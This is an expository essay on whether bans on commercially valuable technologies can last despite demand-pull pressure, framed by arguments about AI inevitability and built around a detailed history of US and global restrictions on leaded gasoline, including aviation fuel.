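# Valuable technologies whose restrictions held despite strong commercial demand

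## The demand-pull argument and what would count against it

Governments sometimes ban or limit a technology that firms sell at a profit and customers want to keep buying. They have done so with leaded gasoline, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and, in Germany, nuclear power. Other restrictions on the same technologies did not hold. A halt on leaded gasoline in 1925 was temporary, the first US ban on asbestos failed in court, and several governments that had decided to give up nuclear power later changed course. Here, a restriction means a law, rule or binding agreement that bans a technology or limits its use.

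This mixed record bears on the common argument that nobody can hold back a technology with enough commercial value for long, because demand wears down any restriction. People in the AI industry now apply this argument to their own products. The argument grew out of demand pull, an older and narrower idea in the economics of invention that expected commercial value drives which technologies people develop and use.

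### Where demand pull comes from

The economist Jacob Schmookler gave the classic statement of the demand-pull argument in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He argued that the profits inventors and their backers expect largely determine what they invent, within the limits of existing knowledge. He was responding to sociologists, including followers of William Ogburn, who thought that inventions follow more or less automatically once the necessary knowledge exists. In an earlier progress report, *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), Schmookler objected that this view could not explain why inventions often appear long after the knowledge they need, or why people make only some of the inventions their knowledge allows.

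His best data came from railroads. Over roughly a century, US railroad patents rose and fell together with railroad investment and share prices. Share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, and all three then declined as cars and trucks took over the railroads' traffic. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did, so waves of invention probably did not cause the waves of investment. The pattern also persisted after the railroads became regulated.

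Schmookler's book compared up to 23 industries and found that differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents on equipment for those industries. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the tests across 245 manufacturing industries, using 15,112 patents from 443 large US corporations. The figures were 54 percent for equipment and 15 to 20 percent for industrial materials. Scherer found that technical opportunity also mattered a great deal. Across the industries that produced the patents, sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation, and sales combined with the type of technology explained 81 percent. Rosenberg (1974), in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth*, had already objected that inventions are not equally possible in every industry. Scherer's results still support demand pull as a tendency, but one that is stronger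 for some kinds of invention than for others.

None of this evidence concerns bans. If anything, the railroad data suggest that inventors leave a field when they no longer expect to profit from it, and a restriction that firms take seriously removes profit much as the truck did for railroad inventions.

### The claim that restrictions do not last

The stronger claim is that demand outlasts restrictions. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state it plainly in *The future of AI is already written*. Their essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argue that bans, like barriers in the stream, "will only delay the inevitable". Their argument combines the two theories that Schmookler set against each other. In their view, physical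 constraints fix the order in which inventions become possible, as Ogburn's followers thought, and economic incentives then ensure that somebody develops each one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a more careful version of the demand-pull argument. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandberg, 2024) reports it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide, unless research and development effectively stop. The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, so it could be true even if a restriction on use holds for generations. For example, miners in a country that bans asbestos still know how to dig it up.

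Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, sees this as a problem of containment, which he defines as the ability to control, limit or if necessary close down a technology at any stage. In *The Coming Wave* (2023) he argues that inventors quickly lose control over where their inventions go. One of his examples is that refrigerator makers never meant to damage the ozone layer with CFCs.

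The most obvious way demand could wear down a restriction is through lobbying. Firms that earn money from a technology have a reason to fight restrictions on it and the funds to do so, while the people a restriction protects are often scattered and unorganised. But firms also lobby for restrictions, and Sandberg's examples are mostly of established industries that wanted the law to stop a competitor. The dairy industry was largely behind Canada's ban on margarine, which began in 1886 and ended in 1949, and music and film companies backed bills in the US Congress against the gramophone and the video recorder.

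Even where a law stands, users may ignore it. The production and use of recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of global enforcement, and chemists design new drugs to avoid the legal definitions. The US government tried to limit strong encryption in the 1990s, but computer code was too easy to move across borders. Sandberg found that none of the bans in his survey was completely effective. He concludes that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to hide, when people have strong incentives to get it, or when many parties have a say, and that they do better against technologies that need large, expensive and visible facilities.

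Foreign competition also adds to the pressure to give up a restriction, because if one country holds back, producers elsewhere can take the market or the military advantage. Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery. Smugglers took the designs out anyway, and industries grew up in Europe and the United States. Embryonic stem cells are a milder case. Sandberg recounts that when the US government withheld federal money from most of that research, individual states put up their own funds to keep it from moving overseas.

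*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total technological determinism. But Barnett and colleagues themselves concede that restriction is easy where substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price, which is how they explain the limits on nuclear power. They also say human cloning seems to be a genuine counterexample, except that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. Their claim is then limited to technologies whose benefits are quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable. This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, because after any restriction that lasted, one can call whatever people used instead an adequate substitute. A fair test depends on whether the substitute existed, and what it cost, when the restriction began.

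### What a counterexample has to show

If the claim is that no restriction on a valuable technology ever lasts, one clear exception refutes it. But not every old ban qualifies.

For a restriction to count against the demand-pull argument, the commercial stakes must have been large when it was imposed. A ban on something that hardly anyone wants to buy is weak evidence, and Sandberg puts human reproductive cloning in this class. The best measures of the stakes are sales, jobs and installed equipment at the date of the restriction, because a successful restriction shrinks the industry and makes the stakes look small in hindsight.

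To count against the demand-pull argument, a restriction must also have reduced use. Drug prohibition has lasted for decades without stopping widespread use. A law also shouldn't be credited with a decline that was coming anyway because customers had already begun to leave.

Somebody must also have tried to overturn the restriction and failed. The challenge might be a lawsuit, a change of government, a jump in prices or a lobbying campaign. Without one, the restriction may not have been tested yet. It must also have stayed in force and reduced use for a minimum period while buyers and sellers still had reason to want the technology. Ten years seems a reasonable minimum. Newer restrictions are classed as surviving so far.

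Even several such cases would not show that restrictions usually last. Anyone who looks for successes will find some, and their number is little guide to whether the next restriction will hold. Failed restrictions on the same technologies therefore deserve as much attention as the ones that held, because the outcome differs even though the product and often the industry are the same.

### Value to society and value to a firm

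However much a technology is worth to the public, a company will base its spending on lawyers and lobbyists on what it expects to earn or lose itself. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in US business since the Second World War captured about 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations. They keep about 7 percent at first, and then imitators, expiring patents and better products reduce their profits by about 20 percent a year. Most of the rest of the gain reaches customers as lower prices. At the average rate of 2.2 percent, an innovation worth a trillion dollars to society would bring its innovators about $22 billion.

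The 2.2 percent figure is an average, and industries differ widely. Drug companies with strong patents may keep much of the gain from their innovations, while forecasters keep little of the gain from better weather forecasting. Nordhaus also counted only profits above a normal return on investment. A manufacturer with an expensive factory will fight to protect its normal profits too, so 2.2 percent probably understates the money available for resisting a restriction on an established product.

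### Cases that others have collected

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (here, putting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the lessons from these cases. The estimates below come from a companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

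| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
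| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Review boards take the blame for harm and get little credit for benefits |

These figures are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. For nuclear power, the summary gives a figure of tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, which is already above the range in the list.

AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially where enforceable rules back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would risk its standing in medicine, and perhaps its existence, as well as a fine. The group also found that limiting a technology's use slows its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants, giving builders fewer chances to learn. This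 is a difficulty for the demand-pull argument, because a restriction that keeps a technology expensive also weakens the demand that is supposed to overcome it.

For AI Impacts, the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the value. It cannot say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Much of the gain from nuclear power would have been better public health, which utilities cannot bill for, and it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from a vaccine two months sooner. Firms could have captured some of the value, since switching from coal to nuclear power in the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year. Still, the doubt seems justified. Geoengineering had no established industry to defend it, and AI Impacts lists CFCs, which did have one, only as a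 plausible case it has not investigated.

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) gives a much longer list. Some of the technologies on it were only delayed, such as mechanised sawmills, which took centuries to reach England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others never arrived, including nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet and a ten-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

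Maas argues that such cases are easy to overlook. People remember new weapons and failures of arms control more readily than projects that never got past the planning stage. Those who do come across such a project tend to assume that it could never have worked. As a result, people underestimate how often restraint has happened.

However, he finds that some projects ended because they looked too costly or unworkable, and others because of infighting. Real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion decided only a few cases. Many of the entries are also weapons or state projects, in which customers and shareholders played little part. Leaded gasoline and asbestos are stronger tests of the demand-pull argument, because each had an industry to defend it.

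Another reason to check predictions of inevitability against the record is that they can be self-fulfilling. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied the belief that AI is bound to transform society and found that it rests less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about history, such as that technology will keep improving exponentially. The historian Henry Adams made a similar assumption in 1904, when he extrapolated a law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

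Fisher and Severini argue that people who think somebody will certainly build a technology have a strong reason to build it first. They write about advanced AI and offer no evidence about bans, but expectations could affect restrictions in a similar way. A manufacturer has reason to start work on a replacement if it expects a ban to last, but will lobby and wait if it expects the ban to collapse.

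### Candidate explanations

Six explanations could account for the difference between restrictions that held and restrictions that failed. They do not exclude one another.

- Health evidence is research showing that the technology injures or kills people.
- Slow phasing means a phase-out, a restriction that tightens on a published schedule and ends in a ban.
- Compensation is public money or valuable rights that a government gives to those who lose by the restriction.
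- Substitutes are other products or processes that do the restricted technology's job at a bearable cost.
- A split among incumbents, the firms already earning money from the technology when the restriction comes, occurs when some of them accept or support the restriction while others fight it.
- Steps that are hard to undo are physical or legal changes, such as the demolition of a plant, that make a return to the technology slow or expensive.

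## Leaded gasoline

The United States restricted leaded gasoline twice. The first restriction, in the mid-1920s, soon failed. The second began in the 1970s and led to a ban that is still in force. Leaded gasoline was a new product with a small market share in the 1920s, but by the 1970s it made up most of the gasoline Americans bought. If strong demand makes restrictions harder to keep, the first should have been easier to keep than the second.

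### What the additive did and who profited

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more power from the same fuel, but it can also make some of the mixture ignite too early. This causes knock, a sharp metallic noise that can be a sign of engine damage. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, raised the octane of gasoline. In the hot cylinder it broke down into fine particles that slowed the reactions that cause early ignition, so engineers could build engines with higher compression.

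Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), discovered in December 1921 that a lead additive stops engine knock. *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik 2005), reports that a gallon of gasoline needed only two to four grams, which cost about a penny. GM's researchers knew of technically better additives but thought lead would make the most money. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded fuel could take 20 percent of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. By Kovarik's account, profits reached ten times that within a decade and ran into the billions by the 1950s.

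Most of the early profit went to three companies. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive. The chemical company DuPont manufactured it and also owned part of GM. The du Pont family controlled more than 35 percent of GM's shares by 1920, according to a 2000 investigation in the magazine The Nation.

### The halt of 1925

Scientists at several universities had warned GM privately that the additive was dangerous. In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied that GM had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923.

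The first known deaths were among the workers who made the additive. They had to open the reactors between batches and push semi-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots while breathing concentrated vapour. In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within about a week. Kovarik counts ten more deaths at a DuPont plant and at least two at GM's site in Dayton, Ohio. New Jersey closed the Bayway operation and, like New York City and Philadelphia, banned sales of leaded gasoline. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales everywhere while the Public Health Service held an inquiry.

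The companies argued that the danger was confined to the factories, because motorists were exposed to the additive only in a very dilute form. The inquiry therefore focused on whether exhaust would harm the general public, and almost all the data on that came from the seller. The US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline, under a contract that let GM control the results and decide when to release them. The Bureau concluded that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial poisons, objected that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

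After a May 1925 conference attended by more than a hundred people, the Public Health Service appointed six medical experts to study leaded gasoline. They examined garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities and found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. They based their estimate of the public's exposure on an Ethyl laboratory test, in which about 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine, and nobody measured the air in actual streets. Kovarik argues that relying on the test was a basic mistake, because deposits build up in an engine only at first and the test lasted just 1,000 hours.

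In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that it had studied only a few people for a short time, that wider use might create new hazards, and that slow, chronic disease might still appear. It asked for the research to continue. Ethyl resumed sales that year.

For the next forty years the lead industry paid for most of that research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, was both the Ethyl Corporation's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe taught that lead was naturally present in the body, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He set that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, and these remained the diagnostic limits until 1980. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that US health agencies now intervene when a child's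 blood lead reaches 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

The industry also told the 1925 conference that it had no alternative to the lead additive. Frank Howard of Standard Oil compared the additive to a gift from heaven. The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have found other anti-knock additives, but dropped them from the programme at the last minute and ended the conference in one day.

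The companies' own papers contradict what they told the conference. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol, and in 1922 he wrote that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. A few months after the conference, Howard told Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, that such blends prevented knock as well as leaded gasoline did, or better.

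It is less clear whether these substitutes were cheap enough. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company told a committee member that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. A blend with 10 to 20 percent alcohol matched leaded gasoline, so the alcohol would have cost 1 to 4 cents per gallon of fuel, minus the value of the gasoline it replaced. Lead cost about a penny per gallon of fuel. On those figures lead was probably cheaper, but alcohol does not look prohibitively expensive. Oil companies had another reason to prefer lead, since every gallon of alcohol in the blend replaced a gallon of their gasoline.

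Leaded gasoline returned because it was profitable, which is consistent with the demand-pull argument, but the restriction it overcame was weak. No national law banned it, and sales had stopped mainly because the company chose to suspend them, a decision it could reverse. Investigators had a few months to detect a kind of harm that takes years to appear, and they treated the lack of proof as a reason to let sales resume. There was also no large industry that needed the lead removed.

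### Catalytic converters and the first lasting limits

Independent evidence against leaded gasoline had begun to appear by the 1960s. Clair Patterson, a geochemist trying to work out the age of the Earth, found lead contaminating his samples wherever he worked. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He also rejected Kehoe's threshold. Oil-industry members of his university's board pressed for his dismissal, and he lost research funding.

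The second restriction, though, began more because of smog than because of lead poisoning. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required 90 percent cuts in cars' emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM proposed to make these cuts with the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns these gases into less harmful ones on platinum surfaces. Lead ruins those surfaces, so cars with converters needed unleaded gasoline.

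GM had left the lead business in 1962, when it and Standard Oil sold the Ethyl Corporation. By the time of the sale, GM had been working on catalytic converters for at least four years. GM had introduced leaded gasoline, but it now needed filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline for cars with converters.

From July 1974, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but the smallest stations to offer unleaded gasoline. Catalytic converters became standard from the 1975 model year, and the EPA required cars that had them to have a filler opening too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump. Demand then shifted from leaded to unleaded gasoline as new cars replaced old ones.

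In late 1973 EPA also issued a separate rule on health grounds. It required refineries to reduce the average lead in all their gasoline from about 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams by 1979. The medical case was still contested. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the evidence of harm at low exposures was not well established. Many public health specialists thought that old paint was the main danger to children and worried that a campaign against gasoline would draw money and attention away from paint.

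The Ethyl Corporation sued. In late 1974 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious", but the full court reversed that decision in March 1976. The majority in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary. An additive could endanger health under the act by creating a significant risk, so the agency did not have to prove actual harm before it acted.

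The 1926 committee had let sales continue because nobody had shown harm to the public. The court upheld the restriction even though the evidence was incomplete. If it had required the kind of proof the committee wanted, EPA would probably have had to wait several years for better data. Even with the ruling, the agency postponed the refinery limits until October 1979, while the number of cars that needed unleaded fuel kept growing.

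### The national blood-lead survey

Better data came from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which measured blood lead in about 10,000 people between 1976 and 1980. The sample was representative of the US population, so the results did not depend on factory workers or on children already suspected of having lead poisoning. Nearly 80 percent of children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead fell by about 37 percent over the four years.

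The amount of lead in gasoline fell over the same period, but other changes, such as food companies using less lead solder in cans, might have lowered blood lead instead. Joel Schwartz, an analyst at EPA, reported in EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) that the relationship between gasoline lead and blood lead remained strong after his team controlled for age, race, sex, income, how urban each person's surroundings were, and lead solder in food cans. Blood lead also rose in summer, when people drove more, and fell again afterwards, which a slow change in diet or housing would not explain. Schwartz estimated that the reduction in gasoline lead had cut blood lead by about 40 percent, which would account for the whole decline.

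An experiment in Turin, Italy, tested the connection more directly. Researchers changed the isotope of the lead in gasoline sold there so that they could trace the metal, and the same change then appeared in residents' blood. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) concluded from studies of both kinds that gasoline had supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

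These results came too late to explain why the restriction began. They mattered more in the early 1980s, when the industry had a good chance of getting rid of it.

### The reversal of 1981–82

In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the lead limits. President Ronald Reagan had promised to cut regulation, and nearly everyone expected EPA to relax the limits. Makers of the lead additive said the limits were pointless because lead was disappearing anyway. Small refiners said they could not comply in time. At first the great majority of the refining industry wanted the limits removed.

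In October 1982 EPA tightened its limits on lead in gasoline rather than relaxing them. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* gives two reasons many refiners had changed sides. The public firmly opposed relaxing the limits, and refiners that had invested in raising octane without lead now cared more about fair competition than about deregulation.

*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) explains why large refiners saw the lead limits as unfair. About 60 percent of refineries counted as small and had easier limits. The smallest could average 2.65 grams of lead per gallon, while large refineries had to come down to 0.5. Several large companies had already installed equipment that could remove more lead than the rules required. If EPA repealed the limits, rivals that had spent nothing could keep using cheap lead. If it kept the limits and ended the exemptions for small refineries,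 the equipment would give those large companies an advantage.

New health findings from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) also made repeal harder to defend in 1982. Public opposition and the refiners' change of mind came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether either alone would have prevented repeal. If the large refiners had not changed their minds, the administration would have faced a nearly united industry asking for a repeal that the administration already wanted.

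The companies that still objected were in a weak position. Federal controls on oil prices and supplies had favoured small refineries in the 1970s, and the number of US refineries grew from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. Reagan ended those controls in 1981, and within two years the number had fallen back to its 1973 level. Small refineries challenged the new lead rules but won only slightly later deadlines.

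The 1982 rules also closed a gap in the earlier limits, which had applied to the average lead content of all the gasoline a refinery made. Under those limits, a refinery that sold more unleaded could put more lead in each leaded gallon. The new rules allowed 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon, so total lead use had to fall as people bought less leaded gasoline.

### Trading and banking lead rights

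Reagan's administration still needed a way to show it had reduced the burden on business. EPA analysts had earlier suggested letting refineries trade the right to use lead, but the idea had attracted little support. The agency now adopted it. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more, as long as together they met the average.

EPA Journal gives an example with two refineries, one using 1.3 grams of lead per gallon and the other 0.9. If each makes one million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter, the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows each 1.1 million grams of lead. The first refinery uses 200,000 grams more than that and the second uses 200,000 less, so the second can sell the first the rights it needs. Together they still use 2.2 million grams, the same total as if each had met the limit itself.

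Two refineries can both gain from trading lead rights if their costs differ. Suppose the first has old equipment and would spend 1.5 cents to avoid each gram of lead, while the second would spend 0.25 cents. Rights typically sold for less than a cent a gram before 1985, so assume a price of 0.75 cents. If the first refinery buys rights for 200,000 grams from the second, it pays $1,500 instead of spending $3,000 to remove the lead. The second spends $500 on removing it and receives $1,500. Together they save $2,500, and no more lead reaches the air than if each had met the limit separately.

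In 1985 EPA added banking, which let refineries reduce lead early and use the saved rights in 1986 or 1987. For example, a refinery that made a million gallons at 0.3 grams per gallon when the limit was 0.5 could bank 200,000 grams. After the limit fell to 0.1, it could use those rights to make another million gallons at 0.3. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the 7.0 to 9.1 billion that EPA had predicted. Newell and Rogers estimate that banking saved over $225 million and that the whole trading system saved hundreds of millions.

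The share of their lead that refineries traded rose from about 7 percent in the third quarter of 1983 to over half in the second quarter of 1987. Rights mostly moved from large refineries to small ones, which paid for them but were still better off than under a single strict limit without trading. Trading therefore worked a little like compensation, except that it used no public money and the payments went to companies that had already adapted.

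Trading in lead rights also made the limits harder to enforce. The rules defined "refinery" so loosely that service stations could mix alcohol into leaded fuel, which lowered its average lead content, and sell the resulting rights. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by early 1985, and about 600 a year later. EPA had expected reports from about 250 ordinary refineries. Some companies claimed rights for gasoline they had never made, and false rights could pass through several buyers before EPA caught them. In 1987, after it began auditing suspect firms, the agency proposed more than $54 million in penalties in 17 cases. Even so, the programme did not raise the legal limit on lead, and lead in gasoline still declined overall despite the violations.

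### The cuts of 1985 and 1986

EPA had expected leaded gasoline to disappear as old cars left the road, but in 1985 it still made up over 40 percent of sales. One reason was that about 16 percent of drivers whose cars needed unleaded fuel used leaded, which wrecked the catalytic converter. Leaded regular was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper. Some motorists got around the narrow filler opening meant to block leaded nozzles, and some filling stations helped by fitting smaller nozzles to their leaded pumps.

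Demand was wearing down the restriction, which is broadly consistent with the demand-pull argument. EPA responded by targeting the price difference between leaded and unleaded gasoline as well as the drivers who misused leaded gasoline. It cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.5 on July 1, 1985, and to 0.1 on January 1, 1986. With so little lead allowed, leaded regular would cost more to make than unleaded, and EPA expected this to stop about 80 percent of the misuse.

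Schwartz and colleagues estimated the costs and benefits of these cuts for EPA. To find the cost, they ran a computer model of the US refining industry, first with a limit of 1.1 grams and then with a tighter one, and took the difference. The table gives their results for 1986, the first full year of the 0.1-gram limit.

| Estimate for 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| **Extra refining cost** | **608** |
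| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| **Benefits without adult blood pressure** | **1,924** |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| **All benefits** | **7,821** |

By far the largest estimated benefit is also the least certain. It depended on two new studies, both based on the national survey, that linked lead to high blood pressure in men. Analysts used these studies to predict about 5,100 fewer deaths among white men aged 40 to 59 in 1986, and valued each avoided death at $1 million. EPA did not rely on this figure when it set the limit, because other scientists had not had time to check the studies. Bernard Goldstein, the agency's head of research, said at the time that a causal link was still unproven.

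Without the blood pressure benefits, the rule's benefits were still about three times its cost. The estimate for children was also conservative. The rule was expected to keep 172,000 children below a blood lead level of 25 micrograms per decilitre, at which CDC then recommended medical follow-up. The estimate counted savings of about $3,500 per child in medical care and extra teaching. It left out permanent damage and any benefit to children who would have been below that level anyway.

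The maintenance savings from removing lead alone exceeded the added refining cost. Lead and the chemicals that refiners added to control its deposits corroded exhaust systems, fouled spark plugs and made oil changes more frequent. Drivers could see the 7 cents a gallon they saved at the pump more easily than the later repair bill. EPA believed that production costs accounted for less than 2 cents of that gap and that the rest came from the way stations priced their fuel. So by 1985 leaded gasoline was worth less to its buyers than its sales suggested. This makes it a somewhat weaker counterexample to the demand-pull argument, although the additive's manufacturers still had profits to protect and opposed the cuts in lead.

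The EPA considered a complete ban as early as 1988 but did not impose one then, because lead protected the valve seats of some older engines from wear. There was little evidence of serious damage. The US Army had run 7,600 vehicles on unleaded fuel for three years, many of them built before 1970, and found only three cases of valve-seat wear. The ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect on January 1, 1996, after a year in which leaded fuel made up only 0.6 percent of gasoline sales. According to Kovarik, average blood lead in young children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

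### How much of the decline the limits caused

Newell and Rogers cite an internal EPA estimate that the limits on refineries caused about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, a share of over half a million tons. Most of the remainder came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that ran on unleaded fuel. On this estimate, the additive makers had some basis for saying that lead was already disappearing, and the limits mainly made it disappear sooner. By 1981 lead use had fallen to a level that fleet turnover alone would not have reached until about 1987.

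Regulation also reduced demand for leaded gasoline. New cars needed unleaded fuel because they had catalytic converters, which carmakers installed to meet the cuts Congress had ordered in other pollutants. The estimate separates the effect of the refinery limits from the effect of the new cars, but both resulted from the Clean Air Act. The share due to regulation as a whole must therefore be well above 36 percent, though calculating it would require guessing what cars would have been like without the Act.

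The turnover also made a ban politically easier. Each year fewer voters owned a car that needed leaded gasoline, and more refineries could make fuel without it. The 1996 ban affected very few cars, whereas a ban in 1975 would have left most without suitable fuel.

### The end of leaded petrol worldwide

West Germany set a strict limit on lead in gasoline in 1976. The British government resisted limits in the late 1970s because it thought lead saved energy, but reversed its position in 1983 after a royal commission found that ordinary blood lead levels were too close to harmful ones. In Japan, over 90 percent of gasoline was unleaded by 1985. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000.

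As these markets shrank, The Nation found, the additive's makers increased sales to poorer countries, some of which were putting more lead in each gallon than had been usual in the West. The main producer, the British company Associated Octel, planned to continue for as long as it had buyers. Venezuela's state oil company sold only leaded gasoline until 1999. All these countries had access to the health evidence, but evidence alone could not provide refineries that could make high-octane fuel without lead, or many cars that required unleaded fuel.

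Some of the later sales depended on bribery. In 2010 Octel, by then renamed Innospec, pleaded guilty to corruption charges in US and British courts and agreed to pay about $40 million. The American case mainly concerned payments to officials in Iraq, and the British case payments to officials in Indonesia, which helped the company keep selling tetraethyl lead. Bribery, a more direct form of commercial pressure than lobbying, won the company some years of sales but did not stop the market from disappearing.

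The World Bank called for a global phase-out in 1996 and estimated that the health savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. In 2001 representatives of 25 sub-Saharan African countries agreed in Dakar to a plan for ending leaded gasoline, and the UN Environment Programme led an international campaign against it from 2002. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery and 25 years after the US ban. The restrictions in rich countries had pushed some sales abroad for a time, but they did not create a permanent market there.

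### Aviation gasoline

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel, the largest remaining legal use of it in US transport. When cars switched to unleaded gasoline, aviation kept lead because many aircraft engines need an octane level that refiners found hard to reach without it. Inside Climate News' *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel* reports that more than 220,000 US aircraft use aviation gasoline and that the country consumes about 180 million gallons of the standard leaded grade, 100LL, every year.

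In 2024 Congress directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to help phase out leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030. The law is much less strict than the rules for cars were. The change must not harm the safe and efficient operation of the fleet, and the FAA's plan has to meet the date only "to the extent practicable". EAGLE, the joint government and industry transition programme, describes 2030 as "a goal, not a cutoff" and notes that no law bans 100LL, the main leaded aviation fuel, in that year.

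In 2025 the FAA introduced a condition that airports receiving federal money must keep the leaded fuel 100LL available until the end of 2030, or until an approved unleaded alternative is widely available. Santa Clara County in California had stopped selling 100LL at two airports in 2022, after a study found raised blood lead in children who lived near one of them. In March 2025 the FAA found that the county had broken its grant obligations and ordered it to allow access to the fuel. The county appealed, and as of August 2026 neither airport was selling 100LL.

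Leaded aviation gasoline, known as 100LL, is difficult to replace. The unleaded fuel UL94 already suits about 70 percent of piston aircraft, but its octane is too low for many high-performance engines. Few airports can afford a second tank and pump, so most stock only 100LL, which every piston aircraft can use. About 100 of the nearly 20,000 US airports sell unleaded fuel. Swift Fuels, which makes UL94, has sold about 5.8 million gallons of unleaded aviation fuel since 2015, roughly the amount of 100LL that US pilots burn in twelve days.

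The FAA (2026) is testing all three higher-octane fuels that are candidates to replace 100LL. Their developers do not currently support mixing them with one another. If the fuels are incompatible, a pilot could land at an airport that has only a fuel the aircraft is not allowed to use. The average single-engine piston aircraft is also about 50 years old, and some manufacturers no longer exist to approve changes or supply parts.

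The FAA's transition plan, published on July 30, 2026, has four phases: testing the fuels, trying them in the market, switching the country, and then switching Alaska. *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* (Ryan, 2026) points out that the plan has no complete national schedule. That will come in a second version after the first phase ends in late 2027, and the FAA does not expect to begin writing the necessary regulations until the second phase. In November 2026, the target was still 2030 for most of the country and 2032 for Alaska (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*). Many remote communities in Alaska depend on piston aircraft for food and medical care, and some receive their fuel by barge and store it for a year or more.

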